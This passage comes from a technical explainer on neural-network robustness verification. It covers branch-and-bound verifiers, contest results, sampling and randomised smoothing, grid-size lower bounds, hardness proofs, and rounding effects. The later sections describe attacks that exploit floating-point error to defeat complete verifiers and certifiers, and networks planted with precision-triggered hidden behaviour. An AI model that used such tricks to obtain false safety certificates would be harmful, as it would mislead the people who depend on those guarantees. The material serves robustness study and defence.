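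Because a ReLU network is linear on each piece, a program can also go through the pieces one by one. *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (Lim, Urtasun and Yumer, 2020) builds on GeoCert, an earlier method that visits the pieces in order of distance from the original input. In each piece, GeoCert calculates the distance to the nearest point where the class changes, if there is one. When the nearest unvisited piece is farther away than the closest change found so far, no closer change exists, so the distance to that change is the maximum safe radius.

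Suppose the margin is again 1.5 − |x|, but the original input is 0.2. The piece to the right of zero contains a class change at 1.5, which is 1.3 away. The other piece begins only 0.2 away, so the search has to visit it too. Its class change is at −1.5, which is 1.7 away, so the maximum safe radius is 1.3. A Lipschitz grid would only narrow this radius to an interval.

Lim and colleagues' method, LayerCert, uses the order of the layers. The neurons of the first layer cut the input space into pieces with flat boundaries, and each later layer cuts those pieces further. If a quick bound shows that the class cannot change anywhere in a first-layer piece, LayerCert can skip all the smaller pieces inside it. They prove that, under certain conditions, even the basic version without such bounds solves fewer and smaller optimisation problems than GeoCert. In both methods, the number of pieces can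 grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

### What the contest tools can prove

The annual verification contest gives the best evidence for bounding and splitting. In both 2025 and 2026, the best tools combined linear bounds with branch and bound and ran on graphics processors. The contest has also grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 benchmarks (groups of related problems) in the main track. The 2026 results list 13 tools and 24 benchmarks.

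In 2026, α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. PyRAT was third with 1,814 points.

The next table shows how α,β-CROWN did on six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Proved | Counterexamples | Undecided |
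|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| NN4Sys (databases and video streaming) | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| cGAN (image generators) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| MetaRoom (camera movement) | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| CORA (small images) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
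| CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |

The number of parameters doesn't predict difficulty well. The tool solved every NN4Sys problem, some on networks with up to 37 million parameters, but left 28 CORA problems undecided on networks with at most about a million. This is partly because of how the contestants set up the problems. CORA allows only about 30 seconds for each problem. The MetaRoom regions are tiny, since the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. The CIFAR-100 set leaves out the images that basic linear bounds can prove robust, so the tool succeeds more often on ordinary images than on this set.

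A new benchmark of 60 problems on robustly trained image classifiers was harder. α,β-CROWN decided 38 of them and Vibecheck 33. The 60 included 18 chosen because α,β-CROWN had failed to decide them in 1,000 seconds. Another benchmark, ViT, uses two transformers that classify small photographs. Its designers shrank them to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters to make verification feasible.

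### Stress tests close to the decision boundary

For most contest problems, nobody knows the right answer in advance. If every tool fails to find a counterexample, the region may be safe or the tools may all have missed one. Troxell and colleagues therefore built 225 problems intended to be robust by construction and ran five leading verifiers on them, with a limit of 600 seconds each. α,β-CROWN proved 193 of them robust and timed out on the other 32. NeuralSAT, which combines bounds with logical search, proved 188, PyRAT 160, Marabou 122 and nnenum 102.

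One group of 31 problems tests verifiers near the decision boundary. Troxell and colleagues first calculated the exact maximum safe radius of small networks with 50 inputs and two hidden layers of at most 100 neurons, using an optimisation method that represents each ReLU by an on/off variable. They then tested whether verifiers could prove regions safe at sizes from half that radius up to 99.99% of it. NeuralSAT proved 27 of the 31 regions safe. α,β-CROWN, the contest winner, proved only 19, so it can fail even on a small network if the remaining margin is narrow enough.

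Another group of 46 problems uses a convolutional network with many pairs of neurons like ReLU(x + 0.1) and ReLU(x − 0.1) in the example. The difference within each pair is never negative, but a tool that bounds the two neurons separately can get a negative lower bound, and these errors add up. α,β-CROWN proved 36 of the 46.

A third set of networks computes polynomials, with a varying gap between the region and a known point on the decision boundary. With a gap of 0.005, α,β-CROWN proved all five problems, in about 8 seconds each. Within a limit of 300 seconds, it proved four of five at 0.001 and only one at 0.0001. Raising the number of inputs from 50 to 300 barely changed the time.

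The evidence from the polynomial networks is weaker than the rest because their labels depend on a numerical search for the boundary. The search starts from 50 random points in each region and can miss part of the boundary. These networks account for 22 of the 225 problems in the main study. α,β-CROWN proved 177 of the other 203, about the same share as for all 225. A polynomial-network region that it failed to prove safe could in principle be unsafe, although no verifier reported a counterexample on these networks.

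### What random samples show

Random sampling avoids both the growing list of subregions and the search for a good bound. If the network misclassifies a share p of the region, the chance that n independent random inputs all pass is (1 − p)^n. With n = 10,000 and p = 0.0003, that chance is about 5%. If 10,000 samples all pass, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 0.0003. The upper limit at this confidence level is about 3/n, so a limit of one in a million requires about 3 million samples.

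The calculation is the same for 5 inputs or 150,000 and for a network of any size. Sampling can also estimate the percentage of inputs that an attacker could exploit, which Meng and colleagues point out worst-case verification does not measure. A worst-case check classes a region as unsafe whether it contains one misclassified image or millions, while sampling can distinguish common failures from rare ones.

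The limit of 0.0003 applies only to the distribution that produced the samples, and an attacker doesn't draw from that distribution. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, each of which can change by up to one grey level in either direction, and the margin is 0.5 minus the average change. If a tester draws each change uniformly and independently, the brighter and darker pixels almost cancel out. The average change has a standard deviation of about 0.02, and the chance that it exceeds 0.5 is below 1 in 10^42. All 10,000 samples will almost certainly pass, and so would a trillion. An attacker who brightens every pixel by one level gets an average change of 1 and a margin of −0.5.

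Finding this failure doesn't depend on chance, because the network's gradient shows which way to change each pixel. A comparable case in the contest is safeNLP, a benchmark of 1,080 sentence-classification problems with 30 inputs each. SobolBox, the entry that relies on sampling, found 203 counterexamples. SuperSimple, which follows the gradient, found 662, as many as α,β-CROWN. SobolBox also gave two wrong answers on the 21 image-generator problems. It probably declared two unsafe regions safe, since it found 10 counterexamples there and α,β-CROWN found 12.

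### Randomised smoothing

Random samples can support a worst-case guarantee if the classifier changes. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to many copies of the input, with the same standard deviation σ for every pixel. It then runs the network on each copy and returns the most common class, and the guarantee applies to this majority vote.

The vote is stable because neighbouring inputs produce almost the same collection of noisy copies. Suppose the network assigns class A to a noisy copy with probability p. Moving the input by an L2 distance d shifts the whole cloud of copies by d. The shift does the most damage if the copies in class A all lie on one side of a flat boundary and the cloud moves straight towards the other side. Even then, the probability of class A is still

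Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the reverse calculation. Class A keeps a majority as long as this is above one half, which holds for every d below

σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

This argument does not depend on any property of the network, so the radius holds against any attacker who changes the input by less than that distance. In effect, the noise provides a known rate of change, which an ordinary network lacks, so checking one input is enough to cover the ball around it.

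Nobody can calculate p exactly, so it has to be estimated from random samples. If all of 10,000 noisy copies fall in class A, then p is at least 0.9997 with 95% confidence, and the radius is 3.43σ. If only 9,000 do, p is at least about 0.895 and the radius drops to 1.25σ. When every copy already falls in class A, extra samples increase the radius only slowly. Doubling it to 6.86σ would take almost a trillion samples, all in class A. More noise also increases the radius, but it makes the images harder to classify.

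In the 784-pixel example with noise of one grey level, all 10,000 noisy copies pass, and the method certifies an L2 radius of 3.43 grey levels. The nearest misclassified image is 14 away, and the attacker's image, with every pixel one level brighter, is 28 away. The same number of passing samples therefore gives a correct worst-case guarantee for a small ball, but none for the box that contains the failure.

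In up to 5% of cases, the samples may overstate p. Raising the confidence to 99.9% lowers this risk and reduces the radius only from 3.43σ to 3.20σ. A bigger limitation is that the certificate covers the vote and not the original network, which may still misclassify inputs inside the ball. Anyone who relies on the certificate has to deploy the vote and run the network on many noisy copies of the input for each prediction. The certified region is also an L2 ball, which contains only a small L-infinity box. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and noise of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a ball of radius 3.43σ contains a box with a radius of just under 4/255. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the box's radius is less than one grey level.

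### The case for keeping chosen points

A check with chosen points can work without the network's weights, so VeriVis could test commercial services whose internals are hidden. A bounding tool needs the weights and a rule for bounding each operation in the network, and such rules are often missing. On the 225 stress tests, nnenum hit an error or an unsupported network 77 times, Marabou 57 times, PyRAT 40 times and NeuralSAT 12 times.

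The advantage of needing only to run the network applies mainly to finite families, where the tests cover every case. A Lipschitz grid needs a valid constant, and calculating one normally requires the network's weights. Random sampling and randomised smoothing also need only the ability to run the network.

Defenders of chosen points can also argue that their tests run the actual code, including its rounding, while a bounding tool analyzes a mathematical model of the network and can itself have faults. Troxell and colleagues found a fault in a popular verifier. A verifier has to rule out every rival class to prove robustness, but in some cases this one returned the result for the last rival it checked, so it could report a region as safe after finding that an earlier rival could win. The developers have since corrected the fault. A loop that runs a network on every entry of a table has less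 room for such errors, but a grid proof relies on a Lipschitz constant to cover the space between tested points, and a program has to calculate that constant too.

Chosen points can also do better when the structure of the network is known. In 22 of the stress tests, the margin's shape guarantees that its lowest value is at a corner of the region, so testing the corners is a complete proof. α,β-CROWN, which doesn't use that fact, timed out on 3 of these tests. For an ordinary image classifier whose pixels can all change independently, nobody has a comparable shortcut for choosing the points, but α,β-CROWN proved 127 of the CIFAR-100 problems with a limit of 100 seconds each.

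## How the number of checks grows with dimension

When all the pixels in an image can change independently, the number of test points depends mainly on the number of pixels. In the earlier grid example, a margin of 0.4 and a Lipschitz constant of 5 for every class allowed a grid step of 0.08 under L-infinity. If the region is a box that extends 0.4 (102 grey levels) in each direction, each input has 11 grid values, from −0.4 to 0.4, and a grid over n inputs has 11^n points. Two inputs need 121 points, ten need about 2.6 × 10^10, and the 784 pixels of a small grey image need about 10^816.

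A finer step increases the number of tests far more in high dimensions than in low ones. Halving the step to 0.04 gives 21 values per input. Two inputs then need 441 tests, about four times as many as before, but ten inputs need about 640 times as many. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of inputs, the running time of their grid search is polynomial in the region's radius divided by the step, but that it is exponential in the number of inputs.

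The grid is slightly wasteful because the outermost values for each input lie on the edge of the box, so half the range each one covers is outside it. Moving the values to −0.36, −0.28 and so on up to 0.36 covers the same box with 10 values per input. For ten inputs, this reduces the number of tests from 26 billion to 10 billion.

With these constants, a test that returns a margin of 0.4 accounts for everything within 0.04, so a box of radius 0.04 or less needs only one test in any dimension. The corners of a box of radius 0.041 are 0.082 apart, so no such test can account for two of them, and each of the 2^n corners needs its own test. For 784 pixels, increasing the radius from 0.04 to 0.041 raises the number of tests from 1 to at least 10^236.

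### Why choosing better points does not help

These numbers might seem to be a fault of uniform grids, which a cleverer choice of points could avoid. For a check that can only run the network, they are not. Suppose the check knows that the margin changes by at most 10 per unit of distance (the two constants of 5 added together), and every test returns a margin of 0.4. Suppose also that it stops while some point x* in the box is still more than 0.04 from every test. Now take a second network, whose margin at any input x is the smaller of

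0.4 and 10 × (distance from x to x*) − δ,

where δ is a very small positive number.

1. This margin also changes by at most 10 per unit, so the second network fits everything the check knows.
2. Every test is more than 0.04 from x*. If δ is small enough, the expression on the right is above 0.4 at every test, and the second network returns 0.4 there too.
3. At x* itself the margin is −δ, so the second network misclassifies x*.

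At every tested point, this network gives the same output as a network whose margin is 0.4 everywhere, so a check that certifies the safe network must also certify this unsafe one. A sound check therefore has to continue until every point in the box is within 0.04 of a tested point, which means the tested points form a covering set.

Comparing volumes gives the minimum size of that set. Each test covers a cube with sides of 0.08, and the box has sides of 0.8, so covering the box takes at least 10^n tests. The shifted grid has exactly that many points, so no smaller set would work. By the same comparison, covering an L2 ball of radius R takes at least (R/r)^n tests if each test covers a ball of radius r.

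The argument still holds if each test is chosen using earlier results, because every result is the same. It also holds if each test returns the network's gradient, because both margins are flat there. Random tests have almost no chance of finding the misclassified point. If x* is equally likely to be anywhere in a 784-pixel box, a trillion tests have at most a 1 in 10^772 chance of coming close enough to detect it. The second network can be a ReLU network with a few thousand neurons for 784 pixels, because its margin uses only distances, maximums and minimums, which ReLU can compute exactly.

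The figure of 10^n applies when every test returns the same small margin. If the original image had a margin above 4, that one test would prove the whole box safe. In *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021) characterise how the optimal number of evaluations for finding a Lipschitz function's maximum to a given accuracy, and certifying the result, depends on the function. This problem had been open since 1991 and was previously solved only partially, in one dimension. Finding the lowest margin is the same task with the sign reversed, so a network with large margins over most of the region can need far fewer tests than the worst case.

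### What reading the weights changes

The argument fails for a program that reads the network's weights, because it can find the dip around x* from them. A network whose margin is 0.4 everywhere may have weights of zero on all its inputs. In that case, interval bounds prove the box safe in one pass, while a check that can only run the network and knows only the loose constant of 10 still needs 10^n tests.

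Some networks can be hard to verify even for a method that reads their weights. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. For robustness, verifying a network means deciding whether the region contains a misclassified input. The problem is in NP because anyone can quickly confirm such an input once they have it. It is NP-complete because every other problem in NP can also be translated into it, so a method that verified every network quickly could be used to solve all those problems quickly too.

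A construction by Ruan and colleagues shows where the difficulty comes from. They start with 3-SAT, a standard hard problem that asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each of the form "at least one of these three statements is true". The network has one input per variable, with positive numbers for true and negative numbers for false. For the condition "a is true, b is false or c is true", one neuron computes

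ReLU(a) + ReLU(−b) + ReLU(c),

which is above zero exactly when the condition holds. The output is the largest of these values after a change of sign, so it is negative only if every condition holds at once. Finding out whether the output can fall below zero therefore solves the original problem. With 100 variables there are 2^100 combinations of true and false, and no known method avoids exponential time on every such list. (Ruan and colleagues ask whether the output can reach zero, but it always can, by setting every input to 0. The construction works if the question is whether it can go below zero.)

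For verifiers, the number of checks usually grows exponentially with the number of neurons. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, explains that a general-purpose logic solver treats every ReLU as a choice between on and off. The solver may try every combination, calling Simplex, a standard method for solving linear inequalities, for each one. With 300 ReLUs there are about 2 × 10^90 combinations. Reluplex extends Simplex to handle ReLUs directly and delays the on-or-off choice for as long as possible. That made the aircraft collision-avoidance networks manageable, but the worst case is still exponential.

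Verification is hard in the worst case even for networks with small weights and sparse connections. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that it remains hard for a network with one hidden layer and a single output. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) concludes that brute-force enumeration is "basically best possible" in how its running time depends on the number of inputs. Like other results of this kind, this conclusion relies on widely believed but unproven assumptions about which problems are hard.

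Enumeration checks the network's linear pieces one by one. With 100 neurons in one hidden layer, there are about 10^30 combinations of on and off, but few of them can occur when the network has few inputs. The maximum number of pieces is 5,051 with two inputs, about 79 million with five and about 19 trillion with ten. Networks with few inputs are therefore easier to verify with either kind of method, and both can become impractical as the number of inputs grows.

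Ruan and colleagues argue that their test-point method, DeepGO, has an advantage because its complexity depends on the number of inputs that change and not on the number of neurons, which is usually much larger. The comparison is fair for the 8 pixels they allowed to change, and DeepGO handled networks of up to 19 layers when the other tools in their comparison had gone no further than 6. But the comparison is misleading for whole images. Methods that depend on the number of neurons can take exponential time, but bounds often fix most of the neurons as on or off before any splitting. DeepGO's nested search has no comparable shortcut. If each level takes ten tests, 8 pixels require 100 million runs of the network and 784 pixels require 10^784.

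The paper's proof that the problem lies in NP also has a gap. The algorithm in the proof guesses which inputs must change and in what order, then optimises them one at a time. In the earlier two-pixel example, changing either pixel alone does not affect the margin, so optimising one and then the other may never reach the failure at (+1, +1).

The exponential time for weight-reading methods is therefore a worst case for networks of a given size, and a trained image classifier may take much less. A check without access to the weights, however, needs 10^n tests even for the easiest network if all its margins are small compared with the constant the check has to use. This difference helps explain how α,β-CROWN could prove most of the contest's CIFAR-100 problems. If one of those regions, with 3,072 inputs, were even slightly wider than a single test could cover, a check without access to the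 weights might need 2^3,072 tests, or almost 10^925.

### Treating groups of inputs as independent

Huang and colleagues reduce the number of tests by treating groups of activations, which they call features, as independent, so that DLV can search each group separately. On handwritten digits, DLV used up to 150 activations in groups of five.

If each activation can take three values, changing all 150 freely allows 3^150 − 1 manipulations, or about 4 × 10^71. A group of five allows 3^5 − 1 = 242, so checking 30 groups separately takes 30 × 242 = 7,260 tests. With the group size fixed at five, doubling the number of activations only doubles the number of tests. The 20,000 activations that DLV could change in VGG16 would need fewer than a million tests.

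Testing each group separately requires a stronger assumption than independent effects. Suppose the margin starts at 1 and each of the 30 groups can lower it by at most 0.04, regardless of changes to the others. The effects are independent and add up. Every single-group test leaves a margin of at least 0.96, so all 7,260 pass. But changing all the groups together can lower the margin by 30 × 0.04 = 1.2, which is enough to make the network misclassify the input. A check could avoid this error by recording how far each group lowers the margin and adding up the amounts, instead of only observing whether the class stays the same.

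Adding up the amounts fails too when groups interact. Take two groups of five activations, and let A and B be the average change in each, between −1 and +1. Suppose the margin follows the formula of the earlier two-pixel example:

1 − 2 × max(0, A + B − 1).

The margin stays at 1 whenever one group is unchanged, so all 484 single-group tests pass. If every activation in both groups goes up by one step, the margin falls to −1. The independence assumption rules out this kind of failure, but the tests cannot show whether that assumption holds.

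DLV also tests some changes to several groups together, by keeping a changed point from each group as it moves to the next. In this example, that finds the failure only if the point kept in the first group has an average change above 0.5, which is true of 21 of the group's 243 possible points. The single-group results don't distinguish these 21 points from the others, since all 243 have the same margin. DLV can also try the groups in different orders, but 30 groups can be ordered in about 2.7 × 10^32 ways.

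There is little reason to expect independence in a trained network. Neurons in the first layer of an image classifier often depend on the same few pixels, and later layers combine what the earlier ones compute. A clean result from 7,260 tests therefore proves nothing about the other 4 × 10^71 combinations unless someone proves independence separately.

### DeepGame's search from above and below

Wu and colleagues also divide the image into features but do not assume the features are independent. Their tool, DeepGame, turns the grid search into a game for two players. One player chooses a feature, and the other changes one value in it by one grid step. They take turns until the image is misclassified or leaves the region. To find the maximum safe radius, both players try to reach a misclassified image as close to the original as possible. With perfect play, they find the distance to the nearest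 misclassified grid point.

The game does not make the problem smaller. Wu and colleagues estimate that the game tree has roughly 1,000^20 (10^60) positions for small images and 50,000^100 (about 10^470) for ImageNet photographs. DeepGame therefore explores only part of the tree and reports an upper and a lower bound, which move closer together as it runs.

The upper bound comes from Monte Carlo tree search. Each round starts at the original image, follows moves that are promising or rarely tried, and adds new positions to the tree. From each new position, the search makes random moves until the game ends. The distance from the original image to any misclassified image found this way is an upper bound on the safe radius, and the search keeps the smallest.

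For the lower bound, DeepGame uses A*, a search method that always continues from the position with the lowest estimated total distance. The estimate is the distance already covered plus a proven safe radius around the current image, derived from the margin and the Lipschitz constants. The lower bound is valid only if the estimate is admissible, meaning it never exceeds the true total. Once the search has explored every position up to a certain number of steps without finding a misclassified image, DeepGame takes the distance at that depth as its lower bound.

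Wu and colleagues demonstrate both searches on a handwritten 4 with 784 pixels. After a few rounds, the upper bound on the L2 radius was 2.84 and the lower bound was 0.012. A distance of 2.84 is about enough to turn eight black pixels white, while 0.012 allows one pixel to change by about three grey levels. The true radius could be anywhere between these bounds, and the upper is more than 200 times the lower. Each round of Monte Carlo tree search typically took minutes, while a round of A* took from minutes to hours as the tree grew.

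They then tested how the gap between the bounds depends on dimension. They divided the same image into ten features and let the search change only the two smallest at first, then more, up to all ten. The budget stayed at 10 rounds of Monte Carlo tree search and 1,000 of A*. The gap widened as the number of features grew. A test on one image is weak evidence for a rate of growth, but the widening is consistent with the exponential cost that they prove.

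The lower bound also needs more care in L2. Wu and colleagues state that all positions at the same depth are equally far from the original, which is true in L1 as long as no step reverses an earlier one. In L2, with steps of 0.1, changing one pixel twice gives a distance of 0.2, but changing two pixels once each gives only about 0.14, so a valid bound has to use the smaller distance. For the same reason, the estimate that guides A* is not always admissible. After the first step it can be as high as 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, even though a misclassified image lies at about 0.14.

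A correct bound for grid points must be reduced by half the diagonal of a grid cell to cover the images between them. For 784 pixels in L2, that reduction is 14 steps. After the search has tested every grid point up to k one-pixel steps away, the nearest untested one may be only √(k + 1) steps away in L2, so the reduced bound is not positive until k reaches 196. A budget of 1,000 rounds is too small to produce even all the three-step images, because the search would have to continue from more than 300,000 two-step images.

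If the grid meets Wu and colleagues' condition at the original image, a single test there is enough to prove a radius of at least 14 steps from the margin. So in L2, a shallow tree over all the pixels adds nothing to what one can prove from one run of the network and a valid Lipschitz constant.

DeepGame can also check whether an image stays safe when changes are confined to one feature. In this version, the player who chooses the feature tries to prevent a misclassification. Wu and colleagues divided a picture of a ship into ten features and looked for the one that withstood the largest changes. In three rounds, the upper bound on the L2 distance it could withstand fell from 2.38 to 1.94 and then to 1.75, so every feature was vulnerable at distances above 1.75. For three of the ten features, changing only one value was enough to cause a misclassification.

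High dimension hinders the search for failures much less than it hinders an exhaustive check. The network that won a traffic-light recognition competition takes images with 37,632 values, and DeepGame changed its classification by altering an average of 4.85 of them. In one case, changing a single pixel made the network classify a red light as green with 90% confidence. On handwritten digits, a version of A* without the admissibility requirement changed an average of 6.11 pixels to cause a misclassification and took about 4 seconds. DLV changed an average of 13.02 pixels and took about 3 minutes.

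This is consistent with the argument about the hidden point x*, which is hard to find because nothing in the rest of the region indicates where it is. In trained networks, the margin usually does decrease towards inputs where the network fails. Each additional pixel gives a search another way to lower the margin, but it also multiplies the number of cases a proof must cover.

### What a billion tests can prove

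Suppose there is time for a billion tests, and each test proves that every point within the same L-infinity radius of the tested point is safe. Dividing the tests evenly among the inputs gives the widest box that can be proved safe.

| Inputs that can change | Tests per input | Widest box, as a multiple of the radius one test proves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31,622 | 31,622 |
| 5 | 63 | 63 |
| 8 | 13 | 13 |
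| 18 | 3 | 3 |
| 29 | 2 | 2 |
| 30 or more | 1 | 1 |

With 30 or more inputs, a billion tests can't verify a wider box than a single test can. Faster computers would help little, because running a million times as many tests would raise this limit only from 30 inputs to 50. A billion tests would take about 17 minutes at the speed Jia and Rinard reported for their collision-avoidance network, and almost three months at the speed Pei and colleagues reported for rotated photographs.

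The exhaustive results from test points fit within these limits. Pei and colleagues' image transformations had one or two parameters, Jia and Rinard's network had five rounded inputs, and DeepGO's result covered 8 pixels.

Covering more inputs in the same time usually gives a weaker guarantee. Larger steps may leave the inputs between tests unaccounted for. If groups of dimensions are checked separately, the result depends on assuming the groups are independent. Random sampling can only put an upper bound on the failure rate.

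Proving a larger radius with each test reduces the number of tests without weakening the claim. If the box is ten times as wide as the radius, doubling the radius cuts the tests per input from 10 to 5. This divides the total by 32 for 5 inputs and by about 10^236 for 784 inputs, but the 784-input case still needs 5^784 tests. The number is manageable for an image only when the radius reaches the edge of the box, so that one test is enough. This can happen for networks trained to have a small Lipschitz constant and large margins.

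## Whether the inputs and arithmetic in use match the proof

Even when a covering set is small enough to run, passing it proves robustness only for the inputs and arithmetic that the proof assumes. Huang and colleagues' exhaustive search assumes that pixels take whole grey levels. Proofs based on Lipschitz constants or bounds usually allow every real value but assume that the network computes without rounding. A deployed classifier may receive pixel values between grey levels, and it may round its calculations.

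### Values between grey levels

Each pixel in a stored 8-bit image can take only 256 levels. Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, describe an image classifier as a network preceded by a normaliser, which converts the stored levels to fractions. Dividing every level by 255 adds no new values between the old ones, so an attacker who can only upload files still has 256 choices per pixel. New values appear when preprocessing combines values from several pixels. Resizing often averages neighbouring pixels, and some normalisers subtract each image's average brightness, so a change to one pixel shifts all the others by a fraction of a level.

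An attacker who can write directly to the network's input has far more choices than one who can only change the image file. The common float32 format, which stores each number in 32 bits, has more than a billion values from 0 to 1. A pixel at level 100 that can change by one level either way has 3 possible values in a file and about 263,000 at the network's input.

In the earlier one-pixel example, the lead of the correct class is 1 − 10 × max(0, 0.2 − |a − 0.5|), where a is now the change in grey levels at the network's input. Suppose a resizing step produces this pixel by averaging two stored pixels, both at level 100. Checking the values 99, 100 and 101 at the network's input gives a lead of 1 each time, so the check passes. But raising one of the stored pixels to 101 makes the average 100.5, so a = 0.5 and the lead is 1 − 10 × 0.2 = −1. The network therefore misclassifies a legal image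 that differs from the original by one grey level in one pixel.

Running the check on the stored pixels finds this failure, because the nine combinations of −1, 0 and +1 include the attacker's image, but it takes more tests. If resizing averages blocks of four pixels, the check must try 3^4 = 81 combinations of stored values for each pixel at the network's input, whereas a check at the input would try only 3 levels. A one-level step is a minimal manipulation only at a stage where pixels take whole-number levels, so that no possible value lies between the step's ends.

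Without the resizing step, a verifier that allows fractions may raise a false alarm on the same network by reporting a = 0.45 as a counterexample, since the lead is 1 − 10 × 0.15 = −0.5. Storing the image rounds the pixel from 100.45 to 100, and the lead returns to 1. The lead is also 1 at 99 and 101, so the region is safe against anyone who can only upload files.

A counterexample that disappears on rounding doesn't prove the region safe, though. Suppose the lead is 3.5 minus the total change in ten pixels, each of which can change by up to one level. Raising all ten by 0.4 gives a lead of −0.5, and rounding restores the original image. But raising all ten by a whole level is legal and gives −6.5. A tool meant to find legal counterexamples therefore has to keep searching after it rounds. The attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) does this when necessary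 by changing one pixel value at a time.

According to that paper, rounding should weaken its adversarial examples only slightly, although the effect matters when the changes are very small. Bu and colleagues found that the effect was often severe. They ran 20 open-source attack tools and compared the success rates before and after converting the results to legal images. Fourteen tools lost some of their successes, and for eight of them the gap exceeded 50%. Only one of the 14 could avoid the problem through its settings. The study covered only attacks, but a verifier that searches real values can return the same kind of illegal image.

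A proof that covers every real pixel value in a box also covers every legal image in it, because legal images have whole-number pixel levels, but a proof for whole-number levels alone doesn't cover fractional values. A counterexample with whole-number levels is valid in both settings, while one with fractional values may be valid only at the network's input.

### Rounding inside the network

Computers usually run networks in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant binary digits: 11 in float16, 24 in float32 and 53 in float64. The computer rounds after each operation, so changing their order can change the result. In float32, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Suppose a network calculates its margin by adding 16,777,216, 1, −16,777,216 and −0.5. Adding from left to right gives −0.5, but adding the two large numbers first gives 0.5, so the class changes even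 though the inputs and weights are the same.

Ordinary networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, so their rounding errors are much smaller. These errors still matter when the margin is close to zero somewhere in the region, and a complete verifier accepts any region whose lowest margin is positive, however small. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this to attack MIPVerify, a complete verifier that translates the network into an optimisation problem. Their method has three steps.

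1. Dim a test image until MIPVerify can only just prove its region safe.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the input in that region with the lowest margin.
3. Make tiny random changes to that input, keeping those that lower the margin when the actual program runs, until the class changes.

One study tested five implementations of the same network in PyTorch, a widely used software library, on 32 handwritten digits and 32 CIFAR-10 images. In 82 of the 320 cases, it found a misclassified input in a region that MIPVerify had declared safe. The implementation using Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, failed on 32 of its 64 cases, while another on the same graphics processor failed on 8.

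The attack needs access to the network's floating-point input. In its default setting, the third step moves a pixel by at most about 0.05 of a grey level, and storing the result as an 8-bit image would usually undo that change. The dimmed starting images also generally have fractional grey levels, which an 8-bit image can't store. The results therefore disprove MIPVerify's claim about real-valued inputs, but they do not show that an attacker could upload a file with the same effect.

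Looser verifiers were harder to fool on these networks. CROWN, which uses linear bounds, proved 29 of the 32 original digits safe but none of the dimmed ones, because its bounds were too loose to prove safety at such narrow margins. Jia and Rinard could still get false proofs from CROWN by designing the network themselves. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues also built networks whose actual robustness differed from what a complete verifier calculated (*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, 2021).

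Work from 2025 extended this threat to the machine that runs the network. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes hidden behaviours that an attacker can plant in a network and that a particular order of addition or numerical precision triggers. Such a network may seem normal when tested on one computer but misbehave on another with the same weights.

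### Counterexamples to an exact certifier

Murray's March 2026 study tested whether Lipschitz certificates are conservative enough to absorb rounding errors. A Lipschitz constant usually overestimates how fast the margin can fall, so most certified inputs have some margin to spare. The study used a certifier that Murray and two colleagues had formally verified earlier, using a computer to prove its code correct. The certifier calculates with exact fractions, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the network. The study certified one network on handwritten digits (MNIST) at an L2 radius of 0.3, one on pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST) at 0.25, and one on CIFAR-10 images at 0.141.

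The continuous search allows any value that the number format can store. It starts from a test image, uses an attack to find a nearby input in another class, then narrows the line between them to a pair of inputs on either side of the class change. It looks for pairs where the radius the certifier guarantees around one input reaches the other. It stopped after finding 30 such pairs for each network in each of three formats, or 270 in all.

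| Format | Radii of the false certificates |
|---|---|
| float16 | 0.0004 to 0.009 |
| float32 | 0.00000004 to 0.000002 |
| float64 | 10^−16 to 5 × 10^−15 |

Murray rechecked every pair in exact arithmetic and confirmed that the second input lay within the certified radius, that the network's rounded computation gave the two inputs different classes, and that the certifier's test accepted the first. Comparing squared distances avoided rounding a square root.

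These pairs disprove the general claim that conservatism makes the certificates sound. However, the float32 radii are too small to matter for image files, because changing one pixel by one grey level is a distance of about 0.004, roughly 2,000 times the largest of those radii.

A separate grid search therefore looked for failures between legal 8-bit images at the standard radii. For every certified test image, it followed the network's gradient for 200 steps, with five restarts, and rounded each result to whole grey levels. It found no counterexample for any of the three networks in float32. The search wasn't exhaustive, so legal counterexamples may exist, but the result suggests rounding is a minor risk for an ordinarily trained float32 network of this kind.

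The result changed when Murray added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the digit network's last hidden layer and set the output layer to subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic, the two changes almost cancel. In float32, neighbouring numbers near 1,000,000 are 0.0625 apart, so a neuron that should hold 1,000,000.03 holds 1,000,000, and the final subtraction cannot restore the missing 0.03. The certifier could not detect the problem because constants added to neurons don't affect the Lipschitz constants.

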